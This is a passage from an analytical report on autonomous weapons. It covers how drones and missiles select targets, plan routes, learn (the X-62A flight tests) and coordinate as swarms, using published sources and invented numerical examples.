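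Finding an NVIDIA Jetson computer in a weapon is weak evidence that the weapon chooses its own target. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia uses the module in several kinds of strike weapon. When Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found one in the new Monochrome cruise missile, it concluded only that the missile "may" use AI. A Jetson could be matching camera images to a map for navigation, or following a target that a person has marked.

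The boldest claim on the Ukrainian side comes from a single source, the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist that ten drones had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls these statements the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers.

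Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. It also reports that Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. An engineer who makes such drones may well know what happened, but also has a commercial interest in how the story sounds. If the account is accurate, the attack was a one-off combat trial, which does not show that the weapon has been fielded.

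Manufacturers add to the confusion. BATTLESPACE Updates' *Unmanned Systems Update* (2026) carries an announcement that Origin Robotics, a Latvian company, has begun delivering "fully autonomous" interceptor drones to the armed forces of Latvia, Belgium and Estonia. The term does not make clear whether a soldier approves each interception. Kayser warns that some companies use "autonomy" as a selling point while others stress human control. Kayser's entry for the Blowfish, a Chinese unmanned helicopter, quotes a description of it engaging targets autonomously once it has an order to attack, but also lists an operator's approval as a condition.

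McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, judges that Russia and Ukraine have both deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield. This fits the evidence that software that completes an operator's attack is widely used and that at least one drone in regular service probably searches for its own targets.

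### The Swedish drone test

In September 2026, several outlets reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and bombed it. The test took place in January at Karlskoga, Sweden. The title of Amir (2026), which begins *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The software came from Scaleout, a company founded by researchers from Uppsala University. The company joined NATO's DIANA programme for new defence technology in 2025, according to 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026).

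Scaleout's first-hand account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (February 2026), shows unusually clearly how a drone gets from a task set by a person to a particular vehicle.

Scaleout trained the recognition software on three types of target: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. When the software recognises one, it estimates the distance by multiplying the lens's focal length by the vehicle's known height, then dividing by its height in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle three metres tall that fills 30 pixels is 100 metres away. If the software mistakes a two-metre car for a three-metre launcher, it will place the car at 1.5 times its real distance. By averaging many estimates, the drone located vehicles to within one or two metres in the test.

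A weighted formula then ranks everything the drone has found, using criteria that people can set for each mission. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides in advance what the drone's ranking favors. In an invented example, suppose a launcher is worth 1.0 and a radar vehicle 0.7, and the software assigns 55% confidence to having seen a launcher and 95% to having seen a radar vehicle. If value counts for 70% of the score and confidence for 30%, the launcher ranks first, 0.87 to 0.78. If value counts for 40% and confidence for 60%, the radar vehicle ranks first, 0.85 to 0.73.

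The ranking changes during the flight. If a more valuable target comes into view, the drone can turn to it without anyone's approval. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again.

The published accounts differ in some details. InternetUA, drawing on Amir's article, reports that the drone chose an armoured engineering vehicle. This is not one of Scaleout's three types, though it may have stood in for another type. InternetUA identifies the drone as ALMA, designed by the arms company BAE Systems, whereas Scaleout lists an Airolit S1. InternetUA also reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous link and never had to intervene, while Scaleout emphasises that the drone can work without any link. BAE's own press release on the three-day event does not mention the strike.

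None of this casts much doubt on the basic result that a small drone can rank and pursue vehicles by itself in fog and snow at −18 °C. However, the demonstration took place on a test range, against vehicles the developers had prepared for. People defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the button to start it.

### Does choosing a target count as setting a goal?

When a V2U picks one tank out of five, it sets a goal in the weak sense, because it starts pursuing a target that no person selected. People disagree about whether it also sets a goal in the stronger sense of choosing what to achieve.

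The case against calling this goal setting is that a person had already chosen the type of target and the area. An officer who tells a sentry to stop any lorry on a certain road has set the sentry's goal, and the sentry doesn't set a new one by stopping a particular lorry. On this view, the drone only selects a target that fits its orders.

How much the person who enters the settings chooses depends on how many objects in the permitted area fit the target profile. If only one fits, that person has in effect chosen it, but if a thousand fit, they have chosen very little. Kayser observed in 2021 that weapons were becoming able to cover larger areas, fly for longer and attack more types of target, and expected the user's role to shrink step by step.

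Recognition errors make it even less certain in advance what the weapon will hit. If an area contains 10 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, software that recognises 90% of the tanks but mistakes 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks will find 9 real targets and 20 false ones. Over open country with only 50 civilian vehicles, the same software would average one false match every two uses. An officer who extends the search area to include a town therefore changes what the weapon is likely to hit without changing the target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that false detections also rose sharply in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds.

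All this is true and important, but it shows that the machine determines more about who gets hit, not that it sets its own goal. The reply confuses a broad task with a vague one. "Everything it sees will be killed" is about as broad as a profile can be, but like a landmine's broad profile, it requires no judgement about what to achieve. Roff's example of an order to take a hill is vague because it doesn't say what to attack. A weapon would be setting goals, in a sense that no V2U or Harpy does, if it could turn such an order into targets, for example by deciding that a bridge matters more than a tank because reinforcements will need it.

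Trained software weakens the case that weapons don't set their own goals. In an older weapon, engineers specified the speed or radar signal that made something a target. In a drone trained on pictures, people choose the label "tank" and the examples, but the training process determines what the software counts as a tank, and it may be that nobody knows exactly what that includes. People still decide that the drone should attack tanks, but they have defined "tank" less precisely than the settings suggest.

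Roff argued in her interview with Conn that a commander has a duty to take precautions and weigh civilian harm "in each attack", and cannot pass that duty to a machine. A commander who doesn't know which objects a drone will attack has trouble meeting that duty, whether or not the drone's choice of target counts as setting a goal.

### The empty hangar

The highest goal a weapon could set for itself is to go to war. Britain's defence ministry calls this the "empty hangar problem", in which someone walks into a military hangar and finds that an autonomous aircraft has decided on its own to go to war. Nobody expects this to happen. As Roff told Conn, people will always be the ones who decide to use these systems.

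A person activated or launched every weapon described here. The Phalanx fires by itself only after a crew switches it to automatic, and somebody launched each of the drones. People still set the highest of the five levels of goal, the purpose of the war, while the lowest is the weapon's next turn.

But the same is true of a landmine or a rifle, so the empty hangar doesn't distinguish a weapon that leaves little to the machine from one that leaves a great deal. Roff raised it for this reason. She thought that asking whether a human is "in the loop" was unhelpful, because a human is always in some loop, and people who are reassured by this overlook the real difficulties. Someone may decide to launch hours before an attack and many kilometres away from it. By the time the weapon attacks, a column of tanks may have left the area and a column of refugees may have arrived.

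### What it would take for a weapon to change its own goal

Roff listed changing goals as a separate ability, and other behavior is easy to mistake for it. The Swedish drone drops one vehicle for a better one by following a ranking rule that stays the same. The Harpy NG likewise follows its settings when it switches to a secondary target entered in advance. In both cases, someone who had read the settings beforehand could have predicted the change from the circumstances.

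For a weapon to change its goal, its software would have to alter the goal settings. It might add a type of target that nobody had entered, give new weights to the old ones, or abandon the task for another. Code that overwrites a list of targets is easy to write, but it is harder to design a planner that would select such a change. A planner scores every option with its current value function, and a change of values usually scores badly. For example, if a drone's value function rewards only the destruction of radars, adding bridges to its targets would not raise its score.

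To change its own task of destroying radars, a weapon would need a higher goal to judge that task against, such as keeping the enemy from crossing a river. It would also need a model of the battle good enough to show that destroying radars no longer served that goal. Even then, the higher goal would have come from people. To revise that goal as well, the weapon would need a still higher one, and at some point the chain has to end in something that people wrote or trained into it.

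No published source on the weapons in this section documents such a change in a fielded system. Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U searches for and selects targets, but doesn't say it revises what it looks for. In Scaleout's design, a drone gets new types of target when it receives an updated recognition model from outside. An army could be keeping such a function secret, and it would be hard to detect, because from the ground a drone that had changed its goal would look much like one that had made an error. Investigators could settle the question for a particular drone if they recovered readable software, like the code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but they seldom do.

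## Planning and learning during a mission

In deliberative control, a machine uses a model of the world to search for the actions with the best predicted result. It often rates actions by cost instead of score, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. This cost may represent distance, fuel, danger or a mixture of these.

### A route with a new obstacle

A hypothetical cruise missile flying toward a ship can pass through point A, point B or both. Its software assigns a penalty of 1 to every kilometre.

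| Leg | Cost |
|---|---|
| Launch to A | 40 |
| Launch to B | 50 |
| A to B | 25 |
| A to target | 60 |
| B to target | 70 |

Flying through A carries a penalty of 100, flying through B carries a penalty of 120, and flying through A and then B carries a penalty of 135. The missile sets off for A.

When the missile gets there, its receiver picks up the radar of a warship near the last leg. Programmers have set the software to add 80 to any leg within reach of such a ship, so the direct leg now counts as 140. Going through B counts as 25 + 70, or 95, so the missile turns towards B. It will fly 135 kilometres in all, 15 more than if the warship had been in its data at launch. The missile has changed course, but its goal is still to reach the same target ship.

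Whether the missile turns depends on a penalty that a person chose. The detour is 35 kilometres longer than the direct leg, so the missile goes round the warship if the penalty is above 35 and straight past it if the penalty is lower.

### Why longer plans are harder

With three choices at each step, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible ten-step plans and about 3.5 billion possible twenty-step plans.

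Route-finding mostly avoids this growth because many sequences pass through the same point, and the planner can discard all but the best route to it. On a map with 10,000 points, it has to find the best route to each point only once, which takes a small computer a fraction of a second. But this works only if the missile's position is all that matters for the rest of the journey. Suppose an aircraft has to attack 20 radars, and the danger on each leg depends on which of them still work. There are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations of working and destroyed radars. The planner may have to consider every point on the map under each combination, which makes more than ten billion situations.

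Uncertainty gives the planner more possibilities to consider. Suppose the missile at A cannot determine whether the radar belongs to a warship or a harmless merchant vessel. If the probability of a warship is p, the direct leg has an expected penalty of 60 + 80p, and the missile should turn away when p is above 35/80, or about 44%. A better planner would also consider using fuel for a closer look, and would need a separate plan for each possible finding. If each of ten steps offers three actions and each action has two possible outcomes, there are 6¹⁰ possible histories, about 60 million.

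When an opponent can react, the danger on a route depends on whether the opponent expects the missile to take it. Suppose the warship can guard either the direct leg or the last leg from B, and its captain knows how the software works but must commit before the missile turns. If the software always goes direct, the captain guards that leg and the route cost is 140. If it always goes through B, the captain guards the last leg from B and the cost is 175. If the software picks either route at random with equal probability, the expected cost is 117.5 whichever leg the captain guards. This is the average of 140 and 95 if the captain guards the direct leg, and of 60 and 175 if the captain guards the leg from B.

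An unpredictable plan can be the best one against a clever enemy, but the people who certify weapons want them to behave predictably. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that randomised algorithms can also speed up a search, because the planner doesn't have to try every combination. But engineers rarely use such algorithms in weapons, flight controls or medical devices, because the system may then behave differently under the same conditions.

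*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes air combat as fast, changing, often adversarial and only partly observable, so the aircraft's sensors never show the whole situation. Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that autonomy is feasible where developers can state the task as a mathematical problem and model the surroundings in advance. Planning a route across open sea meets those conditions much better than fighting a battle does.

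### The Meteor and the LRASM

The Meteor air-to-air missile has been in service on Swedish Gripen fighters since 2016. It can pursue an aircraft far beyond the pilot's sight, and its engine can vary how fast it burns fuel on the way. This gives its software a burn rate to optimise, since a missile that burns too much fuel early may have too little energy left for its final turn. Boulanin and Verbruggen class its homing as deliberative control. If they are right, it is wrong to say without qualification that fielded weapons do not plan.

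The classification is open to doubt, because a missile that searches for an efficient path and one that follows a very good formula can look the same from outside, and MBDA, the Meteor's maker, does not publish the missile's guidance code. Many missiles home by a fixed formula called proportional navigation, which turns the missile at a multiple of the rate at which its line of sight to the target rotates. If the multiple is four and the line of sight rotates by one degree a second, the missile turns by four degrees a second. Mathematicians have shown that, against a target flying straight, a version of this formula gives the interception that needs the least steering effort. A missile using it can therefore fly an efficient path to such a target without comparing any alternatives.

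The American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is a clearer case. It entered service on B-1B bombers in 2018 and on the US Navy's F/A-18 fighters in 2019. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says it can detect an unexpected air defence in its path and work out a way round, much like the missile in the example. A simple formula would not do this well, because the best detour depends on where all the known threats are. The public evidence for this function is weaker than the evidence that the missile is in service, because it comes mainly from the company that sells it.

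Both missiles plan only their route. A pilot gives the Meteor its target, and people choose the ship that an LRASM has to find. Neither missile assesses whether attacking its target is still the best use of its warhead.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

An aircraft that carries several missiles and returns from its mission could have far more to plan, such as which enemy to approach first, when to withdraw and whether to save a missile for later. The US Air Force is testing two uncrewed jets of this kind, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury both first flew in 2025.

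The air force has ordered both into production and wants at least 500 by 2032 (Rogoway 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). Testing continues, so their abilities count as demonstrated but not yet as fielded. In September 2026 the air force was preparing to use them in a large exercise for the first time (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

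The Fury fired an air-to-air missile in July 2026 from a rail under its wing, and the Vengeance fired one in November from an internal weapons bay (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Both fired at a "digital target", which existed only as data. The shots tested whether the aircraft, its data link and the missile worked together. They could not test planning against an enemy, because no aircraft was there to turn away or shoot back.

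Officials describe the software's role in two ways that sound contradictory. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, is pleased that they can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements probably mean that a person authorises the shot and the software carries out the steps that lead to it. How much this leaves to the software depends on the parameters. Marking out a block of sky leaves it much more to decide than marking one aircraft and setting a minimum range, which settles nearly everything.

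Outsiders also know only part of how these aircraft are flown. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter controlled a Fury from the cockpit by giving it "high-level directives". A directive could be as narrow as a point to fly to, or as broad as an order to protect another aircraft, which would leave the software to identify the threat and decide how to respond. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* calls the new aircraft semi-autonomous, able to manoeuvre on their own while taking direction from crewed fighters. This description suggests that they can plan manoeuvres, but doesn't show whether they can plan a mission.

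Turkey and Australia are at a comparable stage. Rogoway reports that their uncrewed jets, the Kızılelma and the MQ-28 Ghost Bat respectively, have carried out similar missile firings. The Turkish aircraft shot down an aerial target, which is a harder test of the missile and radar than a digital target, but it doesn't show who or what chose when to fire.

### Three times at which a weapon could learn

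Software can learn before, between or during missions, and public discussion of "learning weapons" often runs these together.

Training before deployment produces a fixed program. Engineers train recognition software on thousands of pictures of tanks, or train software to fly in a simulator, then end the training and load the resulting program into the weapon. The V2U and other drones that use trained image recognition were trained this way. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 judgement that machine learning in weapons was still experimental no longer holds for training before deployment.

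Between missions, engineers can collect data on what happened, retrain or rewrite the software, and load a new version. People can then test the change before the weapon uses it.

A weapon that learned during a mission would change its own rules based on what had just happened to it. The missile in the route example adds a warship to its map, but its rules for choosing a route stay the same. The Phalanx gun corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets, but its rule for making corrections doesn't change either.

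### How the X-62A learned to fly

The X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has converted for flight research, is the best-documented case of learned control in a combat aircraft. It is not a weapon in service, but its history shows how far learned control has advanced and when the learning takes place.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in which programs flying simulated F-16s fought one another at close range, and then a human pilot. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a program that came second and won all five fights against a graduate of the air force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Its developers trained several policies, which are rules linking situations to actions, each suited to one part of a fight. Another layer of software switched among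 them during the fight.

The training method, reinforcement learning, gives the program a numerical reward for good results and adjusts it so that the rewarded actions become more likely. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron of DARPA told reporters that programs for the X-62A went through "billions" of simulations in this way (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*). The programs consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so training did not discourage manoeuvres that would have broken a real aircraft. Engineers added the limits before anyone flew.

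From 1 to 16 December 2022 the programs flew the real X-62A in 12 test flights, some simulating combat beyond visual range and others dogfights. All the opponents were simulated, according to AFRL, the air force's research laboratory. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the same period.

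In September 2023, software flew the X-62A against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first such combat tests in the air. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disconnect the software but never had to use it in the dogfights. Kohler explains that the risk and the lack of an independent means of control had previously kept machine learning out of systems on which safe flight depends.

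The flights showed that a learned program could fly a fighter safely at close quarters. It is not publicly established that the program could beat a human in the air, because Hefron declined to give the results, which are classified. The air force was confident enough to put its secretary, Frank Kendall, in the front seat in May 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that the air force then planned a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first in operation by 2028.

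It is debatable whether a program of this kind plans. In flight, it may turn the current situation directly into a movement of the controls without considering alternatives. Good and bad outcomes were compared earlier, during training, as they were on paper for proportional navigation. But a neural network might also carry out something like a search internally, which would be hard to detect from its behaviour. Either way, learning gives a machine some of the benefits of planning in situations that change too fast for a long search.

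### From simulated sensors to real ones

As of May 2025, tests of the X-62A still left out much of what makes combat difficult. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an experimental test pilot, the aircraft had not used real sensors, flown where an enemy was interfering, or faced uncooperative opponents.

The first of these gaps has since narrowed. In April 2026 the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor in a pod, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). An infrared sensor detects heat without revealing its own position as a radar does, but it measures distance less well, so the software had to act on incomplete information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter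 Intercept* (2026) says that the software flew the aircraft into a tactical position for an interception. Neither account says the T-38 tried to escape. A Lockheed Martin executive overstated the result by placing it "aboard an operational combat aircraft", since the X-62A is a test aircraft.

A parallel experiment tested safety constraints that stop autonomous software from exceeding limits set by the operator. DefenseScoop mentions that the software came from a third party, which makes such constraints more useful because the air force could limit a program it had not designed.

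Besides the X-62A, the air force has modified several other F-16s so that AI software can fly them. These began flights in June 2026 to check that the new equipment was safe, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. In July a pilot took off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, handed control to the software and took it back to land, Aerospace America reports. The programme behind that flight is working towards fights beyond visual range between several aircraft on each side, where the software would need to look further ahead than in a dogfight, with less certain information. DARPA still describes that ability as something to create.

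### Whether any fielded weapon learns in flight

Even the X-62A has learned only between flights. The clearest account is of Have Remy, a project in which Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin engineers trained software to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes more than 100 in-flight test points. When the software behaved unexpectedly, engineers reproduced the behaviour in simulation, wrote a correction, tested it and sent it to the aircraft within hours. The company calls this cycle "fly-fix-fly".

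Earlier X-62A teams sometimes loaded a changed program from laptops beside the aircraft, and occasionally loaded one after take-off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. People had prepared the new versions, so these changes were not the program learning in flight. The aviation magazine Flying makes this less clear when it describes the aircraft as repeating a cycle of simulation and flight "to train itself".

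No public source documents a fielded weapon that learns during a mission. This is some evidence that none exists, because the developers of the most advanced test aircraft have every reason to advertise such an ability and instead advertise how quickly their engineers can update the software. A secret exception is possible. A broad definition of learning could also include autopilots that adjust their own settings in flight as they measure how strongly an aircraft responds to its controls. The American X-15 rocket plane had one in the 1960s, and a weapon may well have one too, but this kind of learning affects only how the weapon steers, not what it attacks.

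Most weapons are also unlikely to learn much in practice, because a machine can learn from an action only if it gets data on the result. A loitering munition destroys itself in its only attack, so it gets no data on whether it hit a tank or a decoy. A returning aircraft could collect more, but a few engagements provide very little experience for methods that needed billions of simulated ones. When many drones attack in succession, the later ones can benefit from the first attack only if a person or software outside the drone collects the results and passes them on.

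The need for testing is another reason not to let a program rewrite itself over the battlefield, since the rewritten program would not be the one that had passed. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said the X-62A team moved to live flights only after simulation had shown a program to be routinely safe.

### How far up the planning goes

On the public evidence, fielded weapons plan how to reach a target. The clearest example is the LRASM, which plans a route around an unexpected defence, and the Meteor probably plans its approach too. In flight tests, programs have manoeuvred aircraft against human pilots at close range and against a T-38 located by a live sensor, though some of these programs may have been applying earlier training rather than planning during the flight.

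No fielded weapon compares different tasks, as planning the imagined attack on the railway bridge would require. A weapon that did so would need a model of how the enemy behaves and a value for every kind of partial success, such as damaging the bridge but losing an aircraft. No fielded weapon is known to have either. The new combat aircraft would have the fuel, missiles and computing power to use them, but the US Air Force has so far described jets that rely on a pilot for these decisions.

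## How weapons communicate and divide tasks

A single weapon in service today plans little beyond its own route. A group of weapons could in principle do more, by dividing a job among its members and reassigning the work when the group loses one. Such a group is a swarm, but people also use the word for groups that cannot divide work this way.

### Three things people call a swarm

Suppose an air force sends 100 drones against an airfield, with ten of them heading for the fuel store and thirty for a hangar.

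A group of drones is a salvo if planners gave each one a fixed route and target before launch and the drones don't communicate. If ten drones in a salvo of one hundred are heading for a fuel store and defenders shoot down all ten, the other ninety keep to their own routes and the store survives.

If the drones pass data to one another, they form a network. A drone that detects a missile launcher can send its position to the others, which can then fly around it. But each drone keeps its original target, so the fuel store survives here too. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this information sharing, in which every machine pursues its own goal.

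Drones in a swarm also reassign tasks. When the ten stop transmitting, the software redirects some of the thirty from the hangar to the fuel store without a new order from a person.

From the ground, all three can look alike. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on the war in Ukraine, notes that drones following a synchronised plan may seem to coordinate when people did all the coordinating beforehand. The drone light shows that feed fears of Chinese swarms are entirely pre-programmed, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank. Footage of many drones arriving together is therefore weak evidence of a swarm. The group's response to a loss that nobody planned for would be better evidence.

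### Four ways to control a group

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, describes four control structures, which Boulanin and Verbruggen also use.

| Structure | How the group divides tasks | Radio capacity needed | Effect of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects data from every drone and sends each its orders | High | Drones that lose the planner get no new orders |
| Hierarchical | Squad controllers direct the drones, and a higher controller directs the squads | High | A squad may lose contact with the top but keep working together |
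| Consensus | The drones vote or hold an auction | Low | The group may split into parts that make conflicting decisions |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to its neighbours | None, if the drones can see one another | There is no radio link to jam |

A central planner can find a good solution quickly because it has all the data in one place, but sending the data there takes a lot of radio capacity. If ten drones each send video at two million bits a second, the planner must receive 20 million bits a second. Drones that hold an auction can interpret their own video and send only short messages. At 400 bits a message, one second of one drone's video uses as much capacity as 5,000 messages. But the drones may need several rounds of messages to reach a good solution.

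Boulanin and Verbruggen classify hierarchical control as centralised, while Scharre mentions local "squad commanders" as a way to decentralise. Both descriptions can be right, depending on how much a squad controller may decide without consulting the level above. EA Focus, a British-Canadian research project, aimed for a simple hierarchy in which a higher-level drone would identify a target and pass it to a smaller one.

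Emergent control needs no planner and no messages. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes a computer simulation in which 1,000 birds form something like a flock by following three rules. In the classic version, each bird avoids hitting its neighbours, flies in the same direction as they do and stays close to them. Termites coordinate even more indirectly, by responding to changes that other termites have made to the nest. Drones that coordinate in these ways have no radio link for an enemy to jam, though smoke or darkness could still prevent them from seeing one another. The drawback is that commanders may not know in advance what the group will do.

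Boulanin and Verbruggen found that military planners tended to prefer decentralised control for swarms, because a decentralised swarm can grow easily and survive the loss of members. Scharre thought the best swarm would switch between control structures, using plenty of radio capacity when it was available and relying on local decisions when it was not.

People can still direct a group of weapons under decentralised control. In Scharre's account, a commander might give the group a detailed plan, or only a broad task such as finding enemy targets. Operators might also steer it by making targets "attractive" and threats "repellent" in the software. They would then be setting the group's value function, much as engineers set the penalties in a missile's route planner.

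### An auction with three drones

In this invented example, drones A, B and C have to search three areas, one each. Every drone calculates how many minutes it would need to reach each area and sends these numbers to the others as bids.

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Drone B | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Drone C | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The lowest bids win first. A gets North and C gets South, each with a bid of 4 minutes. B is left with Centre, which takes 9 minutes, so the total flying time is 17 minutes.

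In a second round, the drones improve this division by checking whether any two of them would save time by swapping areas. If A takes Centre and B takes North, each needs 5 minutes, or 10 together instead of 13. The total falls to 14, the lowest possible for these bids. With three drones there are only six ways to assign the areas, so a central planner could have compared them all. With ten drones and ten areas there are more than 3.6 million. More efficient methods avoid comparing every one, but a central planner still needs all the bids in one place.

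Then the enemy shoots down A over Centre. Each drone normally sends a short status message every second. After 10 seconds without one from A, the software on B and C auctions Centre again, this time as two halves. B would need 6 extra minutes for the western half and 9 for the eastern, while C would need 8 and 5, so B takes the west and C takes the east without an operator intervening. If C had only 4 minutes of battery to spare, it would not bid, and B would have to search both halves or leave one out.

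However, a drone that loses contact may still be working. If a jammer had cut A's radio without harming it, A would still be searching Centre when B and C arrived. This would waste a few minutes in a search, but in an attack, the same loss of contact could send two drones to a target that needed only one, or leave another target untouched because each part of the group had assigned it to a drone in the other part.

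The drones in this example divide the work and react to a loss, but people chose the areas, the ten-second rule, and minutes as the measure for comparing options.

### What SIPRI found in 2017

Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 55 systems in SIPRI's dataset, about one in seven, that could carry out tasks together with other machines or with troops. Among machines already in service, cooperation with other machines was limited to exchanging or relaying sensor data and target information. Every system that could work as part of a swarm was still in development or at the demonstration stage.

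The easiest form of cooperation was flying or sailing in formation, because each machine only had to keep a set distance from its neighbours. The UTAP-22, an uncrewed American aircraft, had flown in formation with other aircraft in tests. Searching a large region together was harder, and distributing targets among weapons was harder still. Experts nevertheless expected useful cooperation within a few years. Boulanin and Verbruggen were more cautious, because a group needed both a working algorithm and the ability to withstand an intelligent enemy's decoys, false signals and electronic attacks.

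Four years later, Kayser judged that most swarms were still remote-controlled or pre-programmed, although armed forces and companies were making autonomous ones a priority.

### Perdix, the navy's boats and Golden Horde

Groups of drones became more independent as small computers improved. According to RUSI, experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006 took weeks to plan and relied on a computer on the ground. By 2015, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School could control 50 drones from one ground station, but the drones still had little onboard computing power.

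In October 2016, three American F/A-18 fighters released 103 small Perdix drones while flying at about 0.6 times the speed of sound. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had made the drones, which carried no weapons. They flew a surveillance exercise as a decentralised group, one of the largest tested outdoors by then. The Pentagon then looked for companies that could build Perdix in batches of up to 1,000, but there is no public sign that the drones entered service as a swarm.

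The US Navy tried something similar with boats. On the James River in Virginia in August 2014, its CARACaS software let a fleet of 13 boats surround a vessel that might be a threat, with one person supervising. Some of the boats were under remote control. Boulanin and Verbruggen date this exercise to 2016, but the exercise that year used four boats. It was more advanced, because the boats decided among themselves which one would approach an unknown vessel. The navy continued to experiment with uncrewed craft, but has not announced that this swarm became a regular part of its fleet.

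The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme came closer to a weapon. It added radios and new software to the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb already in service, so that several bombs could share data and change targets after release. People had written the permitted responses beforehand, which engineers called "plays", and had marked places the bombs must not strike.

In the first test, in December 2020, two bombs detected a GPS jammer and communicated with each other. But a software-loading error kept the new commands from reaching their navigation systems, so they flew to a fallback point. The air force released four bombs in a second test in February 2021 and six in a third that May. In the third test, the bombs received a new target from a ground station while they were in flight and synchronized their attacks. The air force did not put the modified bomb into service, and it moved the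 work to Colosseum, a digital environment for testing cooperative weapons.

All three programmes therefore demonstrated some coordination, and none produced a fielded swarm that the public knows of.

### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The best candidate for a fielded swarm is a group of drones running software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using the software regularly.

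According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, a typical mission involved three drones. A reconnaissance drone mapped a route to a Russian position, and two others followed with explosives. A person marked the area and authorised the attack. The drones determined which would strike and when, and if one failed, the others took over its task. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) adds that the group could also adjust when a drone's battery ran low. An officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times also said that soldiers set the target and the drones do the rest.

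In that arrangement, a person chooses what to attack and the machines divide the attack among themselves. Accounts differ on when the person gives approval. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe an operator who reviews what the drones have found, confirms the target and then decides whether to engage. Authorising an attack on an area before the drones arrive would instead leave many more decisions to the drones. Both procedures may exist, since units use the software differently, but a general assurance that "a human approves the strike" does not show which one a unit followed.

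The company's usage figures are hard to interpret. In September, Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) relayed a total of more than 70,000 operations. By mid-October, Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) put the number above 82,000. In September 2026, Fink and Westlake, who help develop the systems, reported more than 100,000 missions. Taken literally, these totals rose by 12,000 in about a month and then by only 18,000 in almost a year. Either use slowed sharply or the company rounded or counted differently. None of the totals shows how many missions involved several drones or how often drones took over one another's tasks.

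Sources agree more on the size of the groups. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that one operator could control 20 drones or more, but that the numbers in practice were lower. The main limit was that soldiers still had to physically prepare each drone. Radio capacity was another problem, and Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* mentions that early missions overloaded the networks. Militarnyi refers to groups of three, eight and even 25 in 2026. Kupriienko's aim of swarms in the hundreds has not yet been reached.

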